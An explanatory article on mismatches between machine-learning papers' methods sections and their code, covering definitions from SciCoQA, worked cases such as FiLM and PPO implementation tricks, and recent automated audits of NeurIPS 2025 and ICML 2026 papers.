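# Keeping methods descriptions faithful to code when AI agents co-write experiments

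## What it means for a methods section to match the code

The methods section of a machine-learning paper describes how the authors obtained their results, including which data they used, how they built and trained the model, and how they scored it. The experiment is a computer program that does whatever its code and settings specify, including things the authors forgot, changed late or never knew about. When the description doesn't match the program, readers learn about an experiment that nobody ran, even if every number in the paper is real. People have made such errors for as long as they have published computational work, but the problem has become more pressing now that AI systems write much research code and sometimes the paper too.

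### From plan to paper

A study usually produces five things in order. The first is a plan, written or unwritten, for what the researchers want to test and how. Someone then turns the plan into code. A configuration (a file or command-line settings) sets the values that the code leaves open for each run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers. The run leaves a run record, which contains the code version, the configuration, the logs, the result files with the scores, and the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices so that they can be repeated. Finally, the researchers write the paper text from the result files and what they remember of the earlier steps.

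*What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) divides a published study along similar lines, into claim, design, implementation, outcomes, analysis and conclusion. Errors can enter at every step. A deviation is a difference between the work done and the work planned or requested. A researcher who planned five runs and did three has deviated, but her paper is accurate if it reports three runs. A mismatch is a conflict between the paper's text and the code or run record. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two further problems with reported numbers. A number is fabricated if nothing ever produced it, and misattributed if a run produced it but the paper reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Fabrication also includes reporting a procedure that nobody carried out. The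 safeguard is provenance, the recorded chain from a reported statement or number back to the run behind it.

AI systems now produce some of these objects. A coding assistant writes or edits code at the request of a person who directs the study. A research agent plans, codes and runs experiments and writes them up with little human direction. Surveys of the field describe several levels of autonomy between the two. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), an "automated research assistant" carries out set stages, such as a series of experiments, and then returns control to the researchers, who supplied the hypothesis. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) reserves the role of "scientist" for systems that attempt more of the research process without step-by-step supervision. The same model can serve as a coding assistant or a research agent, depending on how much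 work a person delegates to it.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for research agents. The agent receives a published paper, its code and data, and a scientist's idea for a follow-up. It returns a new paper, the code behind it and the execution logs, and every number in the new paper must trace to a log entry.

### Definition, types and categories

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a dataset of mismatches from published research and artificial ones, gives the most careful definition of a mismatch. It defines a "paper-code discrepancy" as a semantic conflict in which the code does not faithfully carry out the method in the publication. The conflict must be semantic because two programs can differ in every line and still compute the same thing. It must also be meaningful, which the paper defines as changing the scientific logic, the experimental protocol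 or the mathematics.

UKP Lab's *SciCoQA* dataset (2026) distinguishes three types of mismatch between a paper and its code. In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper describes. The dataset's example is normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. L2 normalisation divides by the square root of the sum of squares and turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), while L1 divides by the sum of absolute values and gives roughly (0.43, 0.57). A paper omission is an important component of the code that the text leaves out. A code omission is a step in the text that the code lacks. Differences are the most common type, making up 55.4% of the 92 real cases on the dataset's project page.

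*Dude* (2026), a later system for finding mismatches, uses almost the same scheme and tells the types apart by comparing the paper and the code in both directions. A claim from the paper with no counterpart in the code is a code omission, and a claim from the code with no counterpart in the paper is a paper omission. If a counterpart exists but matches the claim only partly or contradicts it, the system records a conflict.

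Baumgärtner and Gurevych also sort mismatches into six categories by the part of the experiment they affect. Each category appears here with a real example from the dataset.

| Category | What it covers | In the paper | In the code | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Order of steps, operations, core logic | Two unrestricted learned values scale and shift each feature | A function first squeezes both values into the range 0 to 1 | Paper omission |
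| Model | Architecture, initialisation | A three-layer network, with no mention of batch normalisation | Batch normalisation after the first two layers, on by default | Paper omission |
| Loss | The quantity that training minimises | A penalty on negative values of a constraint term | A penalty on positive values | Difference |
| Evaluation | Metrics, scoring logic, scripts | Confidence is the share of sampled answers that are correct | Confidence is 1 if any sampled answer is correct, otherwise 0 | Difference |
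| Data | Datasets, preprocessing, augmentation, filtering | A classifier learns from original and generated images together | The classifier learns from generated images alone | Code omission |
| Training | Learning process, schedule, optimisation | Each worker takes several steps per round and adds up the results | Each worker takes one step | Code omission |

The categories sometimes overlap. In the evaluation case, a question with three correct answers out of ten has a confidence of 0.3 by the paper's formula but 1 in the code. The program then uses that value in later training data, so the error affects training as well as scoring.

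### What does not count, and some hard cases

Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude three kinds of discrepancy. They do not count bugs unrelated to the described method, or default settings that differ from the paper if the user can restore the paper's values through a configuration file or the command line. They also exclude trivial engineering, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to prevent division by zero.

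These rules work less well when a bug changes the method. The loss case in the table comes from a paper on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at minimum cost. In the paper, a quantity ξ must not fall below zero, and the penalty for violations is min(ξ, 0)². A value of −2 therefore gets a penalty of 4, and a value of 2 gets none. The code computes max(ξ, 0)² instead, which reverses these penalties, so it penalizes solutions that satisfy the constraint rather than those that violate it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych count this as a difference between the paper and the code, even though it looks like a typo.

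Their instructions to the language models that helped build the dataset show why. One instruction excludes only bugs "unrelated to what the paper describes". Another, for making artificial cases, treats a bug as code that a person could recognise as wrong without the paper. The reversed sign is a mismatch by either test. The training case is less clear. Its loop stops after one batch, and the lines that would add up the results are commented out. A programmer might well suspect an error without opening the paper, but the dataset still includes the case. The workable rule therefore comes from the first instruction. A bug that changes the procedure the paper describes is a mismatch, whatever the authors intended.

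Unreported defaults are harder to judge. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch of examples. In the model case, a setting turns it on by default, so it seems to fall under the exclusion for settings. But that exclusion depends on the text giving a value to restore, and a reader of this paper has no reason to switch batch normalisation off. Its effect on results can also be large. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) recounts a study of metric learning, in which models learn to place similar items close together. Papers in that field had added batch normalisation and new optimisers alongside their proposed methods, which made the gains from the methods look misleadingly large.

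An unreported default is a mismatch if the results depend on it. This test is often hard to apply, because somebody has to rerun the experiment without the default to find out whether they do. Baumgärtner and Gurevych use a simpler rule and do not count missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Their rule keeps the task manageable but is probably too lenient. Desai and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning that lists under-reported hyperparameters among the reasons why published results for the same algorithm vary so widely.

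A repository also shows only what the code can do. Suppose a paper reports a learning rate of 0.001, and the code defaults to 0.01 but has a command-line option to change it. The paper is consistent with the code. But if the run record shows that the published results came from 0.01, the paper misdescribes its own experiment. A full definition of mismatch therefore has to cover run records as well as code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that in conventional publishing, outsiders rarely have a run's outputs to check.

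Some repositories in SciCoQA are reimplementations by other people, so a conflict between the paper and the code there does not show that the original authors ran something else. Under Baumgärtner and Gurevych's instructions, it is also not a mismatch if authors never released the code for an experiment. A mismatch is a code omission only if the code carries out the procedure but leaves out a step the paper describes.

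Because so much is left to judgement, the results of any search for mismatches depend on who or what does the judging. Often it is an LLM judge, a large language model that grades a paper, its code or a claim. A search can be measured by its precision, the share of flagged mismatches that are real, and its recall, the share of real mismatches that it flags. If a set of papers contains twenty mismatches and a checker flags ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

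### A worked example: FiLM

The algorithm case in the table shows how one short line of code can change a method. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) lets one input steer how a neural network processes another. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used it to answer questions about pictures, with the question steering how the network processed the picture. FiLM replaces each feature F, an intermediate quantity that the network computes, with γF + β. A separate part of the network produces γ and β from the steering input. Neither value has a limit, so FiLM can enlarge a feature, shrink it, reverse its sign or switch it off.

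The paper in SciCoQA uses FiLM to adjust a network to different weightings of its loss. The paper describes this as changing a feature f to σf + μ, where σ is the scale and μ is the shift. The code first passes both σ and μ through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose a feature takes the values 1 and 3, and the network produces a scale of 2 and a shift of −4. The formula in the paper gives 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. The code first applies a sigmoid to the scale and shift, which turns them into about 0.88 and 0.02, so its results are about 0.90 and 2.66. A common next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It would change the formula's results to 0 and 2, erasing the smaller value, but leave the code's results unchanged.

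No other scale and shift would help. A scale below 1 narrows the gap between the two values, but the formula had doubled it from 2 to 4. If the shift is also above 0, a positive feature stays positive. A later layer could multiply everything by a constant, but one fixed weight cannot reverse a feature's sign under one loss weighting and preserve it under another.

Perez and colleagues have some evidence from their own task that the restriction does harm in practice. Their trained network used scales from −15 to 19, and 36% of the scales and 76% of the shifts were negative. When they put a sigmoid on the scale, accuracy on CLEVR, a test with questions about computer-drawn shapes, fell from 97.4% to 95.9%, which was no better than fixing the scale at 1 for every question. The 1.5-point drop is well outside the variation of 0.4 points between repeated runs. But they left the shift unrestricted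 and used a different task, so although the result suggests that the restriction does harm, we can't use it to estimate how much for the paper in SciCoQA.

The case is a mismatch either way, but its label is debatable. Baumgärtner and Gurevych classify it as a paper omission, and the text doesn't mention a sigmoid. It could also be called a difference, because the text does specify how to compute the two values and the code computes them differently.

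### Faithfulness and reproducibility

Faithfulness is about whether a text matches what the program did, while reproducibility is about whether a later attempt obtains the original result. Raff and colleagues, following the Association for Computing Machinery, call it repeatability when the original authors get the same results again from their own code and data, reproducibility when a different team gets them from that same code and data, and replicability when a different team gets them with different code or data. Only replicability requires anyone to read the methods section. The FiLM code could give identical numbers on every rerun, whoever runs it, even though the paper omits the sigmoid.

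Desai and colleagues define reproducibility more strictly. For them, outsiders who rerun code without checking its correctness have achieved only "external repeatability". Reproducibility also requires confirming that the implementation is right, either with the original code (dependent) or by writing it afresh (independent). Their definition therefore covers part of whether a methods section matches the code, which is reasonable, but most people who report that a paper "reproduced" mean something weaker.

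A methods section can also match its code when the code fails to run or a rerun gives a different result. Desai and colleagues describe an attempt by Collberg and Proebsting to execute the code of 601 papers on computer systems. The success rate was 32.3% with little time and no contact with the authors, and 54.0% with ample time and the authors' help. A program that no longer runs may still have an accurate description. A different number on a rerun doesn't prove a mismatch either. In another study that Desai and colleagues cite, sixteen training runs of one small network, identical except for the random seed, ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%.

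### Why readers depend on the text

Every published experiment comes with a written description, but some come with neither data nor code. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) follows a scheme by Gundersen and colleagues that ranks studies by what their authors share, from R1 (text alone) to R4 (text, data and code), and treats R1 as the minimum.

Many readers work from a paper's text even when they could also use its code. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them, so descriptions are often good enough to build from. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes AI agents that do similar work on social-science papers, writing new analysis code from the methods text. One of the study's error classes, "Paper vs. Code", covers cases where the original authors described their code incompletely or contradicted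 it, so an agent that follows the text correctly will get the wrong answer.

A mismatch between text and code also distorts comparisons. A researcher who uses the written confidence formula from the evaluation case and reports 0.3 will seem to do worse than authors whose code returned 1 for the same answers. Readers also use the text to understand why a method worked. Someone who reads the FiLM paper will credit unrestricted scaling and shifting, and may build on that idea, although the code did not implement it.

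A reader puzzled by a paper with human authors can at least ask them about it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues observe that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, yet rely on the report to decide whether to fund a research direction or adopt a method.

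## How mismatches arise when people write both

Mismatches between papers and code are older than AI coding tools, and most have ordinary causes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych name three: the person who writes the paper may not have written the code, authors simplify the text to make it readable, and they change the code later without updating the manuscript. Studies of particular fields add two more. A software library can set part of the method without anyone choosing it, and authors leave out tricks that seem minor to them but produce much of the gain.

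### Different people write the code and the paper

Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025), in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, matched scientific article authors with the GitHub developers of the articles' code. They found that first authors were significantly more likely to have contributed code than other authors. A co-author who checks the methods section may therefore know the program only from the first author's description. In 28.6% of the articles, at least one code contributor was not an author. That figure may be somewhat high, because the matching model misses about one true match in twenty and some contributors may have joined after publication.

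First authors usually draft the text as well, so in many papers the main coder is also the main writer. The writer is further removed from the code when it comes from outside the team, as it often does for baselines, the established methods that authors compare with their own. One common baseline is GRU4Rec, a 2015 recommendation algorithm that predicts which item a shopper will view next from the items viewed so far. Its official code runs on Theano, a discontinued framework, so other people have rewritten the algorithm for newer frameworks.

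*The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) compares six of these rewrites with the official code, which Hidasi helped create. The one in Microsoft's Recommenders collection was a different algorithm with the same name. The other five kept the architecture, but each lacked at least one feature that matters for accuracy, and four also had bugs. None offered shared embeddings, where the model uses the same numerical representation of an item to read it and to score it.

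To separate missing features from bugs, Hidasi and Czapp ran the full official code, the official code with features switched off to match each rewrite, and the rewrite itself. They measured how often the item the shopper viewed next was among the model's top twenty recommendations. On one large shopping dataset, the full version scored 52.9% and the reduced version 30.6%. A popular PyTorch rewrite scored 10.3% as downloaded and 19.9% after they fixed most of its bugs. The best rewrite scored 46.9% on the same data, while the worst result in the study was 99.63% below the official one. Tuning each version separately might narrow these gaps a little, because Hidasi and Czapp chose the settings that suited the full official version.

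A researcher who runs one of these rewrites and writes "GRU4Rec" in the paper has described, probably unknowingly, a method that the code does not implement. The paper's new method then looks better than it is. Readers can seldom correct for this because, according to Hidasi and Czapp, most papers don't mention which implementation of a baseline they used. Hidasi and Czapp have released complete PyTorch and TensorFlow versions that they checked against the original.

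### The text leaves out details to stay readable

Authors also shorten the text on purpose, often by using one name for a procedure with many settings. An example from machine translation is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. The score depends on tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into units. If one rule keeps "rich-text" whole and another splits it in two, the same translation contains different sequences.

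Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system's output in twelve language directions, preparing the text in three common ways. Scores for the same translations differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points, about 1.0 on average. From German to English, the system scored 31.2 with a widely used tokeniser and 33.0 with the official rules of WMT, the field's annual competition, a bigger difference than the improvements many papers report.

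Post then tried to find out which preparation seven well-cited papers had used, and could not tell for four of them. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Another team had split compound words before scoring but mentioned this only on its project website.

Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that fetches the reference translations, applies its own tokenisation and prints every setting in a short line of text. It caught on, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the "gold standard" for published scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same problem among reasoning models, whose developers had used different evaluation software, numbers of random seeds and settings for how randomly a model picks its words.

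### The code or the data change after the draft

Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't give an example of code that changed after its authors drafted the paper. Outsiders can rarely document one, because they would need dated drafts of the paper and the code's history. The nearest well-documented case concerns data. During the 2014 WMT competition, the organisers found problems in the English–German test set and removed about 10% of it, leaving 2,737 sentences. They later corrected the missing sentences and released a full set of 3,004. Post reports that many researchers don't know that two versions exist and don't specify which one they used. A paper that named the test set precisely enough before the second release became ambiguous afterwards without being edited.

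Code can drift from a paper in the same way. GRU4Rec's designers improved the algorithm in 2017, so the 2015 paper no longer covers everything in the official repository. Correcting an error late is riskier. An early version of Post's own research workflow altered the reference translations before scoring, which shifted the results by half a point. If authors fix such an error after drafting their results and rerun only some of the experiments, they will publish numbers from two versions of the code under one description.

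### A library sets part of the method

Most researchers build experiments partly from library functions, whose default settings apply unless overridden. These defaults can surprise users, even in sacreBLEU, a tool for computing BLEU scores. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "GERN1*". By default, sacreBLEU treats the asterisk as a separate unit, so asterisks in the output match asterisks in the reference. The example scores 25.61 with this splitting and 10.18 without it. The example is a single sentence, and the effect on a full test set could be much smaller, but a reader who knows only that the metric was BLEU cannot tell which score to expect.

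A default also mattered in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of one popular algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on 56 Atari games. Even the three best implementations differed significantly in nine games, partly because of how long the software let a game run before restarting it. The original PPO code used a library whose default allowed more than 108,000 frames, while the other two used a library that stopped at 108,000. In the game Atlantis, the original code scored about 2.09 million and the others 0.88 and 0.95 million. When Hundal and colleagues gave the original code the same limit, its score fell to 0.85 million. The change removed the significant differences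 in three of the nine games.

Code can also omit part of a method because a library function doesn't support it. The official GRU4Rec code trains by default with Adagrad plus momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. The Adagrad functions built into PyTorch and TensorFlow have no momentum, so the people who rewrote GRU4Rec with those functions left it out.

Habits spread between codebases in much the same way. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined several popular open-source versions of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided the loss by the length of the model's response, which the PPO formula does not do. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and dividing makes the computation more stable. But responses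 vary in length, so each token, or word fragment, in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100, and training discourages long wrong answers less. A related algorithm, GRPO, has the same division in its published formula. Liu and colleagues argue that the division may partly explain why responses grow longer during training, which other researchers often take as a sign of better reasoning.

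### Tricks that seem too minor to report

In the cases so far, the authors may have been unaware of the mismatch. In others, they wrote the extra steps themselves but left them out of the paper, or mentioned them only in passing, because the steps seemed secondary to the main idea. The evidence for this comes mostly from reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three implementations of the algorithm trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) with the same settings. On a task in which a simulated animal learns to run, the implementations earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. Each figure rests on only five runs, and the researchers also show that two groups of five runs with identical settings can differ significantly on this task, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the largest gap is far greater than the reported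 standard errors of 140 and 256. They concluded that publications often don't reflect such differences, and urged authors to report all implementation details.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared TRPO with its successor, PPO, to find out which details matter. Both algorithms improve a policy, the rule a program uses to choose its actions. TRPO makes each update as beneficial as it can while limiting how far the policy's action probabilities may change. PPO replaces that limit, which takes more computation, with clipping. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, typically 20%, PPO gives no further benefit for changing it in the rewarded direction.

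Engstrom and colleagues found nine changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper described barely or not at all. These include rescaling rewards, normalising the program's observations, starting the network from specially chosen weights and sometimes lowering the learning rate as training goes on. Researchers had widely credited PPO's better results to a different change, clipping. Engstrom and colleagues then tested each algorithm with and without such tricks on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, training at least 80 policies for each average.

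| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the tricks | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the tricks | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the tricks and TRPO without them, and PPO wins by 501, 470 and 220 points. When neither has the tricks, PPO leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, and trails by 56 on Walker2d. Across the table, changing the algorithm shifts the reward by at most 99 to 242 points, depending on the task, while adding the tricks shifts it by up to about 420 to 560. TRPO's win on Humanoid when both have the tricks deserves some caution, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of tricks for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO. The comparison without tricks doesn't have this problem, and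 it alone shows that most of PPO's advantage didn't come from its main idea. PPO with tuned tricks and no clipping also beat PPO with clipping and no tricks on all three tasks.

A larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), tested a broad set of such choices in more than 250,000 experiments and found, to its authors' surprise, that the distribution of actions at the start of training plays an important role. Researchers still treated implementations as equivalent after these findings, and Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers published between 2017 and 2024 that did so. In their own tests, three of five PPO implementations beat a professional human player in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. When they repeated part of a published study with a different implementation of its algorithm, two of the three conclusions they tested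 changed.

### What reviewers reward

Peer review could catch some of these mismatches, but reviewers mostly judge the text. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that reviewers are already short of time, checking code is slow, and mismatches are usually found only after publication, when somebody tries to reproduce the work. An error in the methods section therefore rarely leads to rejection.

Peer review can discourage accurate accounts. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue that reviewers' emphasis on technical novelty encourages researchers to stress complex models even when the gain comes from a simpler change. They cite Melis and colleagues, who examined a series of published improvements in language modelling. The original papers credited new network designs, but the gains came from better-tuned hyperparameters. When Melis and colleagues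 tuned the designs equally well, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

Equations can have the same effect. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because they tend to convince reviewers of a paper's depth even when they are hard to follow. Lipton and Steinhardt use the word "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, now a standard training method. It includes a theorem about convex problems, which are simpler than the neural network problems Adam was meant for, and other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Adam worked well anyway, so the theorem did not explain its success.

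Baumgärtner and Gurevych combine mathiness with undocumented tricks, but Lipton and Steinhardt treat them as separate faults, and a paper can have either without the other. PPO's clipping formula, for instance, is clear, and the standard code implements it. The formula drew attention away from the tricks because it was the part the paper explained. Lipton and Steinhardt describe their account of the causes as speculative and support it with selected examples, many from their own papers.

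The people who know the code best also gain little from checking the text. Brown and colleagues found that the more often researchers contribute code, the lower their h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has) tends to be, even after controlling for field and number of publications. This is only a correlation, but it fits a system that rewards papers more than the code behind them.

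### Which omissions matter

Some omission is necessary. A paper that explained every line of its program would be as hard to read as the program, and Post concedes that full detail is often unwieldy even for meticulous researchers. Readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's early drafts objected more broadly that a field may advance faster if its papers are quick and a little careless. A breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing each one, and later work showed that some of them were unnecessary. The results were so important and the experiments so expensive that it was perhaps not worth waiting for those tests. Lipton and Steinhardt accept the point but reply that in many cases a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing would be enough.

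A paper can reasonably omit a detail if a competent reader who follows the text would still get the same result. This test separates the cases above fairly well. Hundal and colleagues found that the three best PPO implementations also differed in how they limited and averaged the updates to the network. The gaps in the scores remained when they switched these steps off, so a paper could leave those differences out. It could not leave out the limit on frames, because that would change the reader's result. Engstrom and colleagues examined four PPO tricks in every combination and found that three were necessary for the highest rewards, but the fourth, a clipped loss for the part of the network that predicts future reward, was not.

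However, the answer can depend on the task. The frame limit explained the differences in only three of 56 games, so a researcher who had tested a handful of the others would have called it harmless. The answer also depends on what counts as a different result. A difference of one BLEU point matters far more when a paper claims an improvement of half a point than when it claims ten, so it should be compared with the claimed gain. The test also detects only missing details. A reader who includes a useless step because the paper recommends it will get the published result and still misunderstand why the method works.

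Conferences already ask authors a version of this question. On a checklist reproduced in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), authors state whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results "to the extent that it affects the main claims". Because they judge this themselves, those who omit a trick they believe is minor will say yes in good faith.

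## What audits of published papers have found

Some outside auditors rebuild a method from its description, others rerun the authors' code, and a few compare the description with the code. Only the comparison tests directly for mismatches, but readers can easily mistake failure rates from the other audits for rates of false description.

### Rebuilding a method from its text

Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports his attempts to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%) and failed with 93. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and he first tried to implement them between 2012 and 2017, choosing topics that interested him. A paper generally passed if his own code, written with standard libraries, confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway, for example accepting a claimed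 700-fold speed-up if he got 300-fold.

Raff tested whether a paper's text is enough to work from, which is not quite the same as testing whether the text is accurate. He names three possible reasons for a failure: the authors explained the method too thinly, left out small but important details, or described something other than their code. Because he did not look at the code, he could not tell which reason applied to any of the 93 failures. The 162 successes may also include mismatches between text and code, since a method can work about as well without a step the paper describes.

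His rules for choosing papers may also have raised the success rate. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded, and a researcher is most likely to look at the code when stuck.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest was readability, which he defined as the number of times he had to read the paper to complete an implementation. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. The measure is partly circular, because people reread papers that give them trouble. Success also depended on whether the paper stated its hyperparameters or how the authors chose them. It had no significant relation to the year of publication or to whether the authors had released code. This sample therefore gives no clear evidence that authors who share code write descriptions that are easier to build from.

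### Reproduction challenges and checklists

Since 2018, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (*MLRC 2026*, 2026) has encouraged researchers to re-examine published work. In 2026 it is an official NeurIPS track, with 16 accepted papers. Most of them study a single earlier paper closely. Two teams independently reproduced the same fairness method, FACTER, and another two reproduced the same work on interpreting a simple type of neural network. Such studies can establish what went wrong in a particular paper, but not how often it happens, because the papers they examine aren't a random sample.

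Conferences also rely on checklists authors fill in about their own papers. *Build-and-Find*, a 2026 paper about testing codebases that AI agents maintain, includes a completed NeurIPS checklist along with the conference's guidance. According to that guidance, a "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, and accepts alternatives such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. The paper's answer is "yes", with a one-sentence justification that points to the sections reporting its tasks, random seeds and software versions. The checklist may well remind authors to report these details, but the guidance also gives them a reason to answer "yes" when in doubt.

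### AuditOwl and the NeurIPS 2025 papers

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about recent papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They built AuditOwl, an automated system that reads a paper and its code together, and applied it to 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. Because the sample was random, it can be used to estimate results for all experimental papers in the track, which would not be possible with a sample of suspicious papers.

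AuditOwl works in two passes. First, an AI agent compares the paper's scientific claims with the code in the repository. An independent second pass then tries to refute each finding, so that weak ones are removed before a person sees them. This should raise precision, but it probably also discards some real problems. Each remaining finding cites the relevant places in the paper and the code.

For about half of the findings, the agent also writes a small program to test its own claim. In the FiLM case, such a program could feed the network a scale of 2 and show that the code applies 0.88. A person can then run the test without first understanding the whole repository.

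AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the 100 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies across those 87, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. For just 8% of papers, it found the code that produced every result it tried to trace.

Most of the 609 discrepancies are incomplete code or mismatches between text and code, but AuditOwl also reported many technical bugs and serious methodological problems. Incomplete code is a different fault from a false description, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych's rules exclude experiments with no released code. The typical NeurIPS paper therefore has fewer than seven reported mismatches, and the 8% figure measures how much evidence authors released rather than how accurately they described their methods.

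Iversen and colleagues asked eleven machine-learning researchers to judge 120 of the 609 findings, from 30 of the papers. The researchers called two (1.7%) incorrect and twelve (10.0%) either incorrect or trivial. If those 120 are typical, about 550 of the 609 are both correct and worth reporting. Given the sample size, the true rate of incorrect or trivial findings could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

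This precision is good for an automated audit, but the researchers judged only what AuditOwl reported, so their verdicts can't be used to estimate its recall. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites Baumgärtner and Gurevych's finding that the best models they tested detected only 46.7% of real mismatches. If AuditOwl misses a similar share, the papers contain considerably more discrepancies than it found.

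### Rerunning the papers of ICML 2026

Two audits of another large conference, ICML 2026, relied on running experiments. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, organised the larger one with AlphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing papers. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), it ran from 15 July to 2 August. Participants chose a paper, directed a coding agent to reproduce its claims and published a logbook of the commands, code and results. An automated judge then checked the logbooks. The organisers offered prizes, including one for the best falsification or negative result.

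*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Many other attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or the agents had tested the claim only on a small scale.

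These percentages need careful reading because a paper counts as a success if one claim is verified and as a failure if one is contested. The average paper had about 16 claims, so both criteria are easy to meet, and the same paper can meet both. Papers also received different numbers of attempts, and each extra attempt is another chance to verify or contest a claim.

The 23% figure combines two kinds of test. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, told them to attempt an independent reproduction even if no official code, data or trained model was available. They could also replace the paper's AI model with a similar open one if the original was not the paper's own contribution and they documented the change. Agents without official code were testing, as Raff did, whether the text is enough to build from, while agents with it were mostly testing whether the code still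 gives the reported result.

Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers, or 11% of the total. The share must be at least as high among papers that more than one team attempted, since only those could produce a conflict. Some of the falsifications were wrong. In one case, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was incorrect after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

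Mismatches between paper and code can be a small share of the problems such an audit confirms. Abid's confirmed examples include a flawed theorem about robustness, an evaluation distorted by padding tokens (filler that makes text sequences equally long), and a loss function that differed between the theory and the code. Only the last is clearly a mismatch. The theorem was wrong in the paper itself, so making the code follow the paper exactly would not have fixed it.

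SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed a narrower group, all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. Its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. Of those reproductions, 34 confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims, and 8 confirmed more than 80%.

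Cost explains part of these low scores. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%, depending on how many checkable claims SAI required a paper to have. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Many claims had therefore counted against papers even though SAI had not finished testing them. SAI estimated that a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Four papers also depended on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun those experiments as published.

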